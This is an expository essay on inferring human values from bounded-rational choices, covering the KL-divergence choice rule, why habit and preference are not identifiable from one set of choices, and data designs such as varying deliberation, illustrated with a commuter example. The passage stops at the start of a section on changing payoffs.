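# Inferring human values from bounded choices: separating the prior from the utility

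## The task and the ideas it needs

Value learning means inferring what a person values from their behaviour or judgements, so that an AI system can act on it. For example, suppose a person drives to work four days out of five and takes the train on the fifth. An observer with a record of these trips wants to know whether the person prefers driving or drives from habit. An assistant that books a parking space helps if the person prefers driving, but if they fell into driving years ago, when the train was slower, the booking reinforces a routine they might drop after five minutes' thought.

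Information-theoretic bounded rationality is a model of choice that represents habit and preference separately. It starts from the probabilities with which a person would act without deliberating. Deliberation then shifts those probabilities towards actions with higher utility, a number that measures how much the person wants an action or an outcome. The model penalizes this shift. An observer can use the model to state the question about the commuter precisely, but not to settle it, because a strong habit with a weak preference can produce the same trips as a weak habit with a strong preference.

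### Learning values from behaviour

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes ambitious value learning, which tries to learn a person's preferences over long-term outcomes, from narrow value learning, which tries to learn the person's subgoals and the things they want as a means to something else. The commute is a case of narrow value learning, because few people care about a particular train for its own sake.

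The main technical method is inverse reinforcement learning, which computes a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, given a model of how the agent plans. A reward function assigns a utility to each step in a sequence of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward, and an algorithm uses trial and error to find behaviour that earns a lot of it. This works for chess, where a win can count as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, but it works badly for cleaning a table, because nobody knows how to write the reward down.

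Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. The largest application Rawat and Rust know of also concerns travel. Researchers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on it improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

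Knowing the commuter's preferences helps an observer predict behaviour when circumstances change. Copying the behaviour without inferring a reward predicts the commuter's trips well only as long as nothing changes. Denmark, for example, has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that the historical record could not show how Danes would respond to a lower rate. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and used them to predict the effects of other taxes. A lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol was predicted to benefit most citizens, raise tax revenue and reduce carbon emissions. Such predictions depend on estimating the preferences correctly. If the estimate has counted habit as preference, the error may stay hidden until circumstances change.

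To infer preferences from trips, the observer has to assume something about how well the trips serve the preferences. The simplest assumption, that people always choose the best option, fails for the commuter, who would then drive every day or never unless the two options were exactly tied or something differed on the fifth day. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume the person is responding to conditions the observer cannot see, such as rain or an errand. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often instead add a term to the objective that rewards randomness. Under the usual technical assumptions, both approaches give the same formula, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its value. In its plain form, the formula treats all actions as equally likely before accounting for value. It leaves out habit, so an observer who uses it will attribute all of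 the driving to preference.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites earlier work that improved reward inference by modelling people's uncertainty or by learning how their choices fall short. All of that work assumes that the person's way of choosing stays fixed over time, which would be wrong for a commuter who is still trying out the train.

### Expected utility and bounded rationality

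Expected utility theory is the standard account of perfect choice, and it keeps what a person believes apart from what a person wants. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ p(s | a) · U(s),

where the sum runs over outcomes s, p(s | a) is the probability that the person gives to outcome s after action a, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome. The perfectly rational person picks the action with the highest total.

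Suppose two commuters each want only the shortest trip on average. The train takes 40 minutes. The car takes 30 on a clear road and 60 in a jam. The first commuter puts the chance of a jam at 20%, expects 36 minutes by car, and drives. The second puts it at 50%, expects 45 minutes by car, and takes the train. They want the same thing and differ only in what they believe about traffic. A third commuter might also put the chance at 50% but enjoy driving enough to accept ten extra minutes, and so would drive. An observer who sees only the trips cannot tell whether a driver thinks jams are rare or enjoys driving.

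Perfect choice requires complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences and the ability to solve what is usually a complex optimisation problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, wanted to replace this ideal with behaviour that fits "the access to information and the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms". Models in this tradition differ widely, but in many of them the person searches until they find an option that is good enough.

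The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses an example to show why the limits matter to an observer. Someone offers people £100 to give the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Most people know the arithmetic needed to work out the answer, 181 and 457, but most will fail to give it in time. An observer who assumed perfect choice would have to conclude that they did not want the money.

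Habit is harder to classify. The same textbook argues that habits can maximise expected utility with little effort. For example, most people brush their teeth in the morning without weighing it up, and they are right to. It also describes a person who walks along a highway because the nicer route through the park never comes to mind, which is a mistake by the walker's own standards. Someone who "drives from habit" could be in either situation, and only the second gives an assistant a reason to suggest the train.

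### KL divergence as the cost of deliberation

A model with a starting distribution needs some measure of how far deliberation has moved the person away from it. Information-theoretic bounded rationality uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write Q(x) for the probability of action x before deliberation and P(x) for its probability afterwards. Then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

with natural logarithms.

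Suppose that without thinking the commuter would drive or take the train with equal probability, and after thinking drives with probability 0.8. The divergence is 0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.193. If the commuter would have driven with probability 0.8 anyway, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and the divergence is 0. The trips look the same in both cases. The divergence also depends on direction, and a commuter who started at (0.8, 0.2) and ended at (0.5, 0.5) would have a divergence of about 0.223. The divergence is infinite if P gives any probability to an action that Q rules out, so an agent in this model, like the walker who never thinks of the park, never takes an option that is missing from its starting distribution.

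In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) justify using the KL divergence to measure the effort of deliberation by modelling deliberation as a random search, in which the agent draws options until it hits a target. A commuter whose habits give the train a starting probability of 0.2 needs five draws on average to reach it, and log 5, or 1.609, is the KL divergence from that starting distribution to taking the train every day. A commuter with no habit, who starts from even odds, needs less deliberation to settle on the train, with two draws on average and a divergence of log 2, or 0.693.

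The logarithm comes from three requirements on the cost. It must vary continuously with the probability of the target, add up when the agent narrows its options in stages, and rise as the target becomes less likely. Probabilities multiply across stages, and only the negative logarithm turns those products into sums while meeting the other two requirements. It is fixed up to a positive factor, which the model writes as 1/α, where α measures how much the agent can deliberate. At α = 0 the agent follows its starting distribution, and as α grows without limit it picks the best action. The cost grows more slowly than the time spent thinking, since going from 5 draws to 25 only doubles it.

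### What the data can determine

A quantity is identifiable from the data if no other value would have produced the same observations. If a quantity is not identifiable, collecting more of the same kind of data does not make it so. With ten more years of the same commute to study, the observer could estimate more precisely how often the person drives, but still could not separate habit from preference.

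Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Adding ten to the utility of every action changes no choice, so the observer can never recover the absolute level but does not need it. Other failures can mislead the observer. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can always take the logarithm of each action's observed frequency and treat it as the reward. For the commuter, this gives −0.223 for the car and −1.609 for the train, and the standard formula turns these numbers back into four drives and one train trip a week. The fit is perfect whatever the person wants, so if the person drives purely from habit, the numbers measure the habit. In problems with many steps, the same method includes an action's future consequences in its immediate reward, and predictions can go wrong once actions begin to lead to different results.

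In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) use "feasible set" to mean all the reward functions that remain equally plausible given the feedback. More feedback can shrink this set, but if more than one reward function is left, the reward is only partially identifiable. They observe that most existing methods then pick an arbitrary member of the set and treat it as the true reward.

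Beliefs raise the same difficulty. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the analysis from rewards to the agent's whole model of the world, and finds that behaviour only partly determines that model. Researchers usually need an assumption from outside the data to infer the rest. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, whose reward is easier to specify than a commuter's. By assuming a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, researchers could recover the players' beliefs about where to serve.

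### Where the model came from

In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun described a decision as a change from an initial distribution, which encodes the agent's prior behaviour, to a final one that balances the gain in utility against a penalty for the change. Their α is a temperature, the inverse of the resource parameter above. In the 2015 paper, they and three co-authors gathered the theory into one presentation and challenged some beliefs that expected utility theory has made common, including the belief that probability and utility are orthogonal concepts.

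In 2018 Braun presented the model to alignment researchers at the first Human-Aligned AI Summer School in Prague. It was on the programme because an AI system needs to account for how sparse information and limited computation constrain people in order to understand them. Daniel Filan lectured there on value learning and human irrationality in planning, and Abram Demski lectured on a version of decision theory in which probability and utility mix. *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2026* announced the school's sixth edition for July 2026.

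Jan Kulveit's *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, published later in 2018, argues that human beliefs and motivations can hardly be separated. Kulveit, a co-founder of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (AXRP podcast, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, 2024), called this a best guess about how minds work and disclaimed any formal training in cognitive neuroscience. If the guess is right, more data may not be enough for the observer, because there may be no separate preference to find.

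### Three meanings of "prior"

Work on this subject uses the word "prior" for three different probability distributions.

The **action prior** Q gives the probability that the agent would take each action if it did not deliberate at all. A commuter with a settled routine might have a prior of 0.8 for driving and 0.2 for taking the train. Q describes a tendency to act, so it is neither true nor false.

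A **world belief** gives the probabilities of states of the world, such as a 20% chance of a jam. Traffic data can show it to be wrong. The notation can be confusing because Ortega and colleagues use Q both for the prior probability of an action, Q(x), and for the probability of an observation y after that action, Q(y|x). An observer who mistook the commuter's routine for a belief that the car is faster might send a train timetable and see no change in the commuter's behavior.

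The **preference distribution** comes from active inference, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and acts to make some of those predictions come true. The distribution assigns high probability to the outcomes the agent wants. Kulveit's post describes subsystems of the mind that each track a variable, such as hunger or social status, "predict" its desirable state, and prompt action when reality falls short. A commuter's preference distribution might assign 0.95 to being at work by nine even though the commuter manages it on three days out of five. The 0.95 represents what the commuter wants, so its inaccuracy as a forecast is not a flaw.

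### The steps of the task

An observer who wants to learn a person's values with this model has to do the following, in order:

1. Write down the choice rule, which turns an action prior, a utility and a resource parameter into choice probabilities, and work out what one set of choices leaves undetermined.
2. Collect data that separates the action prior from the utility.
3. Decide what the action prior stands for in the person under study, and whether any of it deserves to count as a value.
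4. Separate the person's beliefs about the world from their preferences, including in theories that write preferences as probabilities.
5. Allow for human error whose form the observer does not know, both in everyday behaviour and in the comparisons that people make when they help to train an AI system.
6. Choose what an assistant should do with the resulting estimate.

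## The choice rule, and why one set of choices cannot separate prior from utility

An agent in this model gains utility by deliberating and pays for it in effort. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) combine the gain and the cost in one quantity, the free energy, and the agent acts with whichever distribution P makes it largest:

F(P) = Σ P(x) · U(x) − (1/α) · KL(P‖Q).

The sum is the agent's expected utility when it acts with probabilities P. The other term is the KL divergence from the action prior Q, multiplied by 1/α to convert it into units of utility. With α = 2, each unit of divergence reduces the total by half a unit of utility. Where an action has uncertain results, U(x) is its expected utility, so U(x) already accounts for a commuter's beliefs about traffic.

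The name "free energy" comes from physics. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) compares a decision-maker to a physical system that changes state when it computes. Utility takes the place of energy, and the penalty for deliberation that of entropy. Physicists usually minimise free energy, but here the sign is reversed, so the agent maximises it.

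Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty*, derive the same objective from a fixed limit. Their agent maximises expected utility within a limit on deliberation or, alternatively, deliberates as little as possible while securing a required level of utility. The standard method for constrained optimisation replaces either limit with a trade-off between utility and deliberation, with α set so that the solution meets the limit. If every utility doubles, an agent with a fixed trade-off deliberates more and favours the better options more strongly, while an agent with a fixed limit on deliberation chooses exactly as before.

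### From the objective to the choice rule

The probabilities in P must add up to 1. To maximise F under that condition, subtract λ · (Σ P(x) − 1) from it, where λ is a number still to be found, and set the derivative with respect to each P(x) to zero:

U(x) − (1/α) · [log(P(x)/Q(x)) + 1] − λ = 0.

Solving for the logarithm gives

log(P(x)/Q(x)) = α · U(x) − (αλ + 1).

The bracket at the end is the same for every action. Taking exponentials therefore makes P(x) equal to Q(x) · exp(αU(x)) times a constant, and the constant has to be whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the choice rule:

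P(x) = Q(x) · exp(αU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(x) · exp(αU(x)).

A zero derivative does not prove that this is a maximum. For that, write P* for the distribution in the rule, solve the rule for U(x), and put the answer back into the objective. For any distribution P at all,

F(P) = (1/α) · log Z − (1/α) · KL(P‖P*).

The divergence is zero when P equals P* and positive otherwise. So for positive α, the rule gives the only maximizer, and the maximum value is (1/α) · log Z.

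The commuter's habits give the car a probability of 0.8 and the train 0.2. If the train is worth one unit of utility more than the car and α = 1, the weights are 0.8 for the car and 0.2 · e = 0.544 for the train, so the commuter takes the train with probability 0.40. The expected gain over always driving is 0.40. Subtracting 0.11 for deliberation leaves a free energy of 0.30 (after rounding). Without deliberation, the expected gain would be 0.20.

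The probability of taking the train rises to 0.65 at α = 2 and to 0.97 at α = 5. It passes one half at α = log 4 (about 1.39), where the preference exactly cancels the habit. Below that value, the commuter usually drives despite preferring the train.

The two limits follow from comparing any two actions x and y:

P(x)/P(y) = [Q(x)/Q(y)] · exp(α · (U(x) − U(y))).

At α = 0 the exponential is 1, so the ratio equals the prior's ratio and the agent follows Q. As α grows without limit, so does the ratio whenever x has the higher utility, and all the probability ends up on the best action. If several actions tie for best, they share it in proportion to their prior probabilities. Ortega and Braun also allow negative α, which moves the agent towards the worst action. They use this to describe an environment that works against the decision-maker.

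Ortega and Lee (2014) point out in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that, at the maximum, U(x) − (1/α) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) has the same value for every action. They interpret the subtracted term as a penalty that an imaginary adversary sets after seeing the agent's probabilities. The penalty is highest for the actions whose probability the agent has raised most relative to Q, and it leaves the agent indifferent among all actions. The commuter at α = 1 wants the train more, but has already shifted so far towards it that shifting further would add as much penalty as utility.

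When the prior Q is uniform, it cancels, and the rule becomes the Boltzmann-rational rule, where probability depends only on utility. Economists use this version to model players in games under the name quantal response equilibrium. Ortega and Braun treat the Boltzmann-rational rule as a special case of their own and call the distinction between a prior policy and a utility fundamental to their notion of bounded rationality.

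The rule is also open to an old criticism of such models, because the ratio between the probabilities of two actions does not depend on the other options. Suppose a commuter with a uniform prior likes the car and the bus equally and takes each half the time. If the bus company paints half its buses a different colour and the model counts them as a new option, it predicts that the commuter will drive only a third of the time. Ortega and Braun answer that a change in the set of options may change the prior, and α as well. A prior that splits the bus's half between the two colours gives the sensible prediction that the commuter still drives half the time. But an observer who accepts this answer can no longer assume that a prior measured with one set of options holds with another.

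### Why the cost is a KL divergence

The argument from random search, in which an agent draws options until it hits a target, gives a cost of −(1/α) · log Q(A) for narrowing the choice to a set of options A. Ortega and Braun support the same formula with a physical example. A single gas molecule moves freely in a box, and a piston pushes it into a part of the box that it would have occupied by chance with probability p. At constant temperature, the work this takes is proportional to −log p. They argue that setting a coin, a door or a train to one of its two states fixes the same amount of information, but that each device has its own conversion factor between information and work. In the decision model, 1/α is that conversion factor. The example makes a logarithmic cost plausible for physical devices, but it does not show that a brain uses close to the minimum work. Ortega and Braun leave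 the relation to time and memory, the usual measures of computation, for future research.

An agent that rules out options ends up with its prior Q restricted to A, and the KL divergence of this restricted distribution from Q is exactly −log Q(A). Most deliberation makes some options more likely without ruling any out. To cover these cases, the argument also requires that the total cost be the same whether the agent decides in one step or several. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) states that under this requirement the relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence, is the only possible cost function.

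Suppose a commuter starts with equal probabilities for car, bus and bicycle and ends at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divergence of the final probabilities from the starting ones is 0.201. The commuter could instead decide first whether to take the car, which moves that probability from one third to 0.6, a divergence of 0.148. In the remaining 40% of cases, the commuter then chooses between bus and bicycle, moving from even odds to 0.75 and 0.25, a divergence of 0.131. The second step therefore adds 0.4 · 0.131 = 0.052 on average, and the two steps again total 0.201 when added before rounding.

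Sampling supports the rule in a different way, by explaining how an agent could follow it without calculating it. In the rejection sampling scheme used by Ortega and colleagues, the agent draws an action x from its prior and accepts it with probability exp(α · (U(x) − U*)), where U* is at least as high as the best available utility. If it rejects the action, it draws again. The accepted actions follow the choice rule exactly, although the agent never works out Z or compares all the options. For the car-and-train commuter with U* set to the utility of the train, this takes about two draws on average at α = 1 and 4.9 at α = 5. In the limit of large α, the agent accepts only the train, which takes five draws on average because the train's prior probability is 0.2.

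If a bounded agent had to maximise the free energy explicitly, it would face a harder problem than a perfectly rational agent, because it would have to optimise both the utility and the resources used to optimise it. Ortega and Braun avoid this paradox by assuming that the agent does not reason about its limits. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an outside observer can use the free energy to describe the result.

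Their own model of the search resembles drawing numbered balls from an urn and keeping the highest number so far. Each further draw helps less than the one before. In an example with numbers from 1 to 10 and a penalty of 0.02 per draw, the best stopping point is 35 draws. They then prove that the distribution of the best of α draws is close to the choice rule with parameter α, with a gap of at most exp(−(α − ξ)δ), where ξ and δ are positive constants. The theorem only loosely supports reading α as an amount of search. Both distributions concentrate on the best option as α grows, so they would eventually agree anyway. When α is below ξ, the bound is greater than 1, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about the commuter who deliberates a little, which is the case that matters for telling habit from preference. Rejection sampling is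 the better argument there because it matches the choice rule exactly at every positive α.

### Other ways to measure the cost

Gottwald and Braun ask which functions can measure the cost of deliberation if that cost need not be the same in one step as in several. They begin with the smallest change that can reduce uncertainty, which they call an elementary computation. Without prior knowledge, it moves a little probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. Welfare economists study the reverse operation, which transfers income from a richer person to a poorer one. With a prior, an elementary computation moves probability from an option with a lower ratio P(x)/Q(x) to one with a higher ratio. Any function that rises with every elementary computation can serve as a cost of deliberation.

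This allows a large family of cost functions of the form Σ Q(x) · f(P(x)/Q(x)), where f is strictly convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t · log t gives the KL divergence. Choosing f(t) = (t − 1)² instead gives the sum of the squared changes in probability, each divided by the prior probability.

Gottwald and Braun prove that the KL divergence is the only measure of deliberation in this family, up to a constant factor, that adds up exactly across steps. They also prove that as α rises in the KL model, the agent deliberates more by every measure they allow. So α orders agents by how much they deliberate, whichever of these measures we use.

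They suggest that the KL divergence is the minimal cost of a decision, the part that remains however efficiently the decision is made, because the other costs in the family are at least as high in one step as in several. An agent could then lower the cost by splitting a decision into steps. For example, under the squared cost, picking one option from four equally likely ones costs 3 in one step, but halving the list twice costs 1 + 1 = 2. However, splitting a decision can also raise the cost. For the commuter who goes from equal probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squared cost is 0.38 in one step and 0.42 when the commuter first decides about the car. The case for the KL divergence as the cost that does not depend on the number of steps is therefore stronger than the case for it as a minimum.

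Ortega and Lee mention further replacements. For example, an investor in modern portfolio theory weighs returns against a risk term that is quadratic in the portfolio, and Ortega and Lee's imaginary adversary can also be constructed for that term. Gottwald and Braun also consider agents whose structure prevents them from reaching some distributions, whatever resources they use. The choice rule need not hold for such an agent, even if the cost is a KL divergence.

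### What the choices determine

Suppose the observer has watched for so long that the frequencies give P exactly, and suppose the agent follows the rule. Taking logarithms of the rule gives

log P(x) = log Q(x) + α · U(x) − log Z.

The last term is the same for every action, so the choices determine the sum log Q(x) + αU(x) up to a constant, but not how much of it comes from the prior and how much from the utility. With n actions, the observer has n − 1 independent frequencies. The unknowns are n − 1 independent prior probabilities, n − 1 differences in utility, and α. For car, bus and bicycle, the observer has two frequencies and five unknowns.

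It is easy to write down the alternatives. Take any other prior Q′ that gives every action a positive probability, and define

U′(x) = U(x) + (1/α) · log(Q(x)/Q′(x)).

Then Q′(x) · exp(αU′(x)) = Q′(x) · exp(αU(x)) · Q(x)/Q′(x) = Q(x) · exp(αU(x)). The weights are the same, so Z and all the choice probabilities are the same. If the new prior makes an action more habitual, the action's utility falls by exactly the amount that keeps its frequency unchanged.

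The pairs (Q, U) and (Q′, U′) give the same free energy F(P) for every distribution P, including those the agent never adopts. Replacing Q and U with Q′ and U′ adds Σ P(x) · log(Q(x)/Q′(x)) / α to the expected utility and the same amount to the deliberation penalty, so the two changes cancel. Even an observer who could measure how much free energy the agent would lose by acting differently could not tell which prior it had.

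The exchange also works in the other direction. Given any finite utilities U′, the prior

Q′(x) = P(x) · exp(−αU′(x)) / Σ P(y) · exp(−αU′(y))

reproduces the observed choices. So no ranking of the actions, however odd, conflicts with the data, as long as the observer is free to choose the prior.

Q′ must give every action a positive probability because the agent never takes an option that its prior rules out. If an agent never cycles, the model with finite utilities implies that the agent's prior gave cycling zero probability, so the utility of cycling could be anything.

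Gottwald and Braun point out that Bayesian inference has the same form. The posterior belief is proportional to the prior belief multiplied by the likelihood of the data, so Bayes' rule is the choice rule with α as the number of data points and U as their average log-likelihood. An observer who knows only that a juror ended up 60% sure of guilt cannot tell how strong the evidence was, because it may have raised the figure from 50% or lowered it from 90%.

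In a 2010 paper, Ortega and Braun came close to stating that prior and utility are equivalent. They match every probability distribution with a utility function, equal to the logarithm of the probability times a positive factor, plus a constant. The agent's initial distribution therefore has its own utility. A new goal adds a target utility to it, and the agent's final behaviour matches the sum. Ortega and Braun remark that varying the initial distribution is equivalent to varying the initial utility. In the notation used here, the observer can recover the final utility, U(x) + (1/α) · log Q(x), but cannot separate its two terms.

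They also give a reason for treating the whole sum as a utility. They interpret one event as more probable than another because it is more desirable. This removes the problem by definition, since a commuter who drives from habit then counts as wanting to drive. But it doesn't help an assistant decide whether to suggest the train.

When Pedro Ortega presented the theory of Ortega and colleagues at Microsoft Research in Cambridge in March 2016, the abstract listed "an equivalence class of behaviourally indistinguishable decision problems" among its properties. An equivalence class here is a set of decision problems that all lead to the same choices. The version that Ortega and colleagues work out keeps the prior fixed and exchanges α for utility. Ortega and Braun have the formula in their thermodynamics paper. If the resource parameter changes from α to α′ while P and Q stay the same, the new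 utility is

V(x) = U(x) − (1/α − 1/α′) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The formula for changing the resource parameter from α to α′ is useful for decisions with several stages, because each stage can then have its own parameter. In a single choice, the formula only multiplies every utility by α/α′ and shifts them all equally, since log(P(x)/Q(x)) is αU(x) minus a constant. An agent that deliberates twice as much and cares half as much therefore makes the same choices. The observer cannot tell how strongly the person feels, but the rescaling preserves the order of the options as long as α is positive.

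Changing the prior does not preserve the order, and for an assistant that is a much more serious gap. Allowing both changes at once gives the full class for this model:

U′(x) = [αU(x) + log(Q(x)/Q′(x))] / α′ + constant,

for any full-support prior Q′ and any positive α′. Ortega and Lee make a broader point about objectives of this sort, which is that for any given behaviour one can always construct some objective that the behaviour maximises. If the observer also gives up the assumption that the agent follows this choice rule, the set of explanations grows further, as *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* argues for planners of any kind.

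Replacing the KL divergence with another cost from Gottwald and Braun's family does not help. Setting the derivative to zero as before, with observed probabilities all above zero, gives

U(x) = (1/α) · f′(P(x)/Q(x)) + constant,

where f′ is the derivative of f. The observer still needs Q to find U. And because f is strictly convex, f′ is increasing, so every smooth cost in the family puts the actions in the same order, from the highest ratio P(x)/Q(x) to the lowest. Someone who doubts the KL divergence should distrust the sizes of the estimated utilities. The ranking depends only on the prior.

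### A commuter with three ways to work

Suppose a commuter drives on 60% of days, takes the bus on 30% and cycles on 10%, and suppose the observer somehow knows that α = 1. The rule then gives U(x) = log(P(x)/Q(x)), up to a constant. With the constant set to zero, three different priors lead to these utilities:

| Action prior (car, bus, bicycle) | U(car) | U(bus) | U(bicycle) | Cost of deliberation | Best option |
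|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.59 | −0.11 | −1.20 | 0.20 | Car |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | −0.41 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 0.35 | Bicycle |

With the uniform prior, the commuter has no habits and all the differences in frequency come from preference. The car's utility is higher than the bicycle's by log 6, or 1.79, because the commuter drives six times as often as they cycle. An observer gets the same answer by treating the logarithm of each frequency as the reward.

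If the prior equals the commuter's choice frequencies, the commuter does not deliberate and is indifferent among the three options. They drive on most days out of habit. An assistant that replaced the car trips with bus trips would not reduce their utility, although it would disrupt their routine.

With the last prior, the commuter would drive on nine days out of ten and cycle on one day in a hundred if they didn't deliberate. Deliberating makes them cycle ten times as often and drive a third less. They prefer the bicycle to the car by log 15, or 2.71, yet they choose it less often than any other option, because the habit is strong and they can deliberate only a limited amount.

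The bus can also have the highest utility. If the commuter values it at 1 and the other two at 0, a prior of about 0.74 for the car, 0.14 for the bus and 0.12 for the bicycle produces the same week of choices. This prior is plausible, since many commuters who own a car could be people who would drive on about three days out of four if they did not think about it.

The observer does not need an exact prior to rank two options. The commuter prefers the car to the bicycle if the prior odds of driving over cycling, meaning the odds before deliberation, are below 6 to 1, and prefers the bicycle if they are above. For the car and the bus, the threshold is 2 to 1. If the observer could establish that the prior odds were below the threshold in both comparisons, the car would be the commuter's favourite under any value of α. Misjudging the prior odds between two actions by a factor of k shifts the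 estimated difference in their utilities by (1/α) · log k.

However long the record of trips is, it does not show which of the three commuters the observer is watching. The three would behave differently from one another if they had more time to think, so the observer needs data collected under different conditions.

### Whether the rule makes values easier to extract

A commenter on *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* agreed with Kulveit that inferring an agent's values is seriously difficult, but doubted that the theory of the predictive brain was the right way to show it. The commenter remarked in passing that values seemed easier to extract from models of this kind, the models of bounded rationality discussed at the Prague summer school, because they make an action's probability "a monotonic and continuous function of the action's utility".

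For a single action, with everything else fixed, the premise is correct. Differentiating the choice rule gives

∂P(x)/∂U(x) = α · P(x) · (1 − P(x)),

which is positive whenever α is positive and the agent takes x some of the time but not always. Suppose the commuter's bus trips rise from 30% to 40% of days, with the prior, α and the utilities of the other options unchanged. Then the utility of the bus must have risen, and at α = 1 it must have risen by log(1.556), or 0.44. An observer can use the rule in this way to track a change in preference without knowing the prior at all, because the unknown Q is the same before and after and drops out of the comparison.

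The conditions are demanding, though, because the same rise in bus trips would follow if the bus stayed as attractive as before and both other options became 0.44 less attractive. It would also follow if the commuter's habits had changed, perhaps after a month with the car at the garage. A rise in α can have the same effect if the bus is among the better options, since more deliberation moves probability towards those.

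Comparing different actions is harder still, and it is what an observer usually wants to do. Since the rule multiplies each action's exponential by that action's own prior probability, each action has its own curve from utility to probability. All the curves rise, but they start from different heights. The commuter takes x more often than y exactly when

α · (U(x) − U(y)) > log(Q(y)/Q(x)).

If Q(x) and Q(y) are equal, the right-hand side is zero and the more frequent action has the higher utility. With a uniform prior this holds for every pair, so the frequencies rank the actions by utility. If x is more habitual than y, the right-hand side is negative, and x can be more frequent even if its utility is lower. This is why the car is the most common choice in the last row of the table despite having the lowest utility.

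The remark is more defensible as a comparison with other theories of the mind. In this model, utility is a separate term in the rule, and an observer who knows Q and α can solve for it exactly, up to a constant. Kulveit's guess about the mind has no such term. But the monotonic relation doesn't help the observer find Q, and without Q the observer can't tell whether the commuter likes their most frequent choice best or least.

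## Collecting data that separates the two

To separate habit from preference, an observer has to see the same person choose under different conditions and know how the conditions differ. The choice rule is P(x) ∝ Q(x) · exp(αU(x)), so the observer can try changing the resource parameter α, the utilities or the set of actions. These changes range from very informative about the prior to completely uninformative.

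### Changing how much the person deliberates

Suppose the commuter who drives on 60% of days, takes the bus on 30% and cycles on 10% agrees to spend some weeks planning each trip carefully the evening before. Write α₁ and P₁ for ordinary weeks, and α₂ and P₂ for weeks with planning. If the prior and the utilities stay the same, taking logarithms of the choice rule and subtracting gives

log P₂(x) − log P₁(x) = (α₂ − α₁) · U(x) + constant.

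The prior cancels when the observer divides each action's probability in the weeks with more deliberation by its probability in the weeks with less. The higher this ratio, the higher the action's utility. To rank the actions, the observer only needs to know which weeks involved more deliberation.

Three different priors explained the commuter's ordinary week equally well. They make different predictions once α rises:

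| Action prior (car, bus, bicycle) | α = 1 (ordinary week) | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.89, 0.11, 0.00 |
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.90, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.17, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.02, 0.25, 0.74 |

If planning makes the commuter drive more, they like driving. If planning changes nothing, they are indifferent and drive from habit. If it makes them cycle four times as often, they like the bicycle best, and an assistant has good reason to suggest it.

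The choices in the two conditions still don't determine the prior. If we multiply the prior by exp(cU) for any number c, rescale it to add up to 1, and subtract c from α in both conditions, every choice probability stays the same, because Q(x) · exp(cU(x)) · exp((α − c)U(x)) equals Q(x) · exp(αU(x)). For the commuter in the last row, c = 1 gives a prior of (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), with α equal to 0 in ordinary weeks and 1 with planning. With c = −1, the prior is about (0.98, 0.02, 0.001), and α is 2 in ordinary weeks and 3 with planning. The observer therefore knows that this commuter likes the bicycle best, but not whether they deliberate at all in an ordinary week.

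This family of priors has only one free parameter, c, which cannot exceed α₁ because α cannot be negative for someone who deliberates towards what they want. The prior odds of driving over cycling must therefore be at least 6 to 1, the odds in the ordinary week.

The observer can settle on one prior by learning the ratio r = α₂/α₁. The prior is then

log Q(x) = log P₁(x) − [log P₂(x) − log P₁(x)] / (r − 1) + constant.

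With r = 2, this recovers the prior (0.90, 0.09, 0.01). An observer who wrongly thought r was 3 would get (0.79, 0.18, 0.03). They would still rank the options correctly, but their estimated prior would be too close to the choices in the ordinary week, so they would attribute too much of that week's behavior to habit.

A condition with no deliberation would also separate the prior from the utility, because choices made without deliberation follow the prior alone. Schach, Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Quantifying Motor Task Performance by Bounded Rational Decision Theory*, suggest mixing in trials with almost no resources, provided that the prior adapts much more slowly than people decide. They warn that people given no time may not respond at all, rather than choosing at random from the prior. In their experiment, ten people reached for whichever of four targets lit up, under a looser or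 a tighter limit on reaction time. Under the tighter limit, the average reaction time fell from 202 to 154 milliseconds, but the information that the movements carried about the target fell only from 1.56 to 1.42 bits, so even a tight limit can be far from zero deliberation.

### Changing what the options pay

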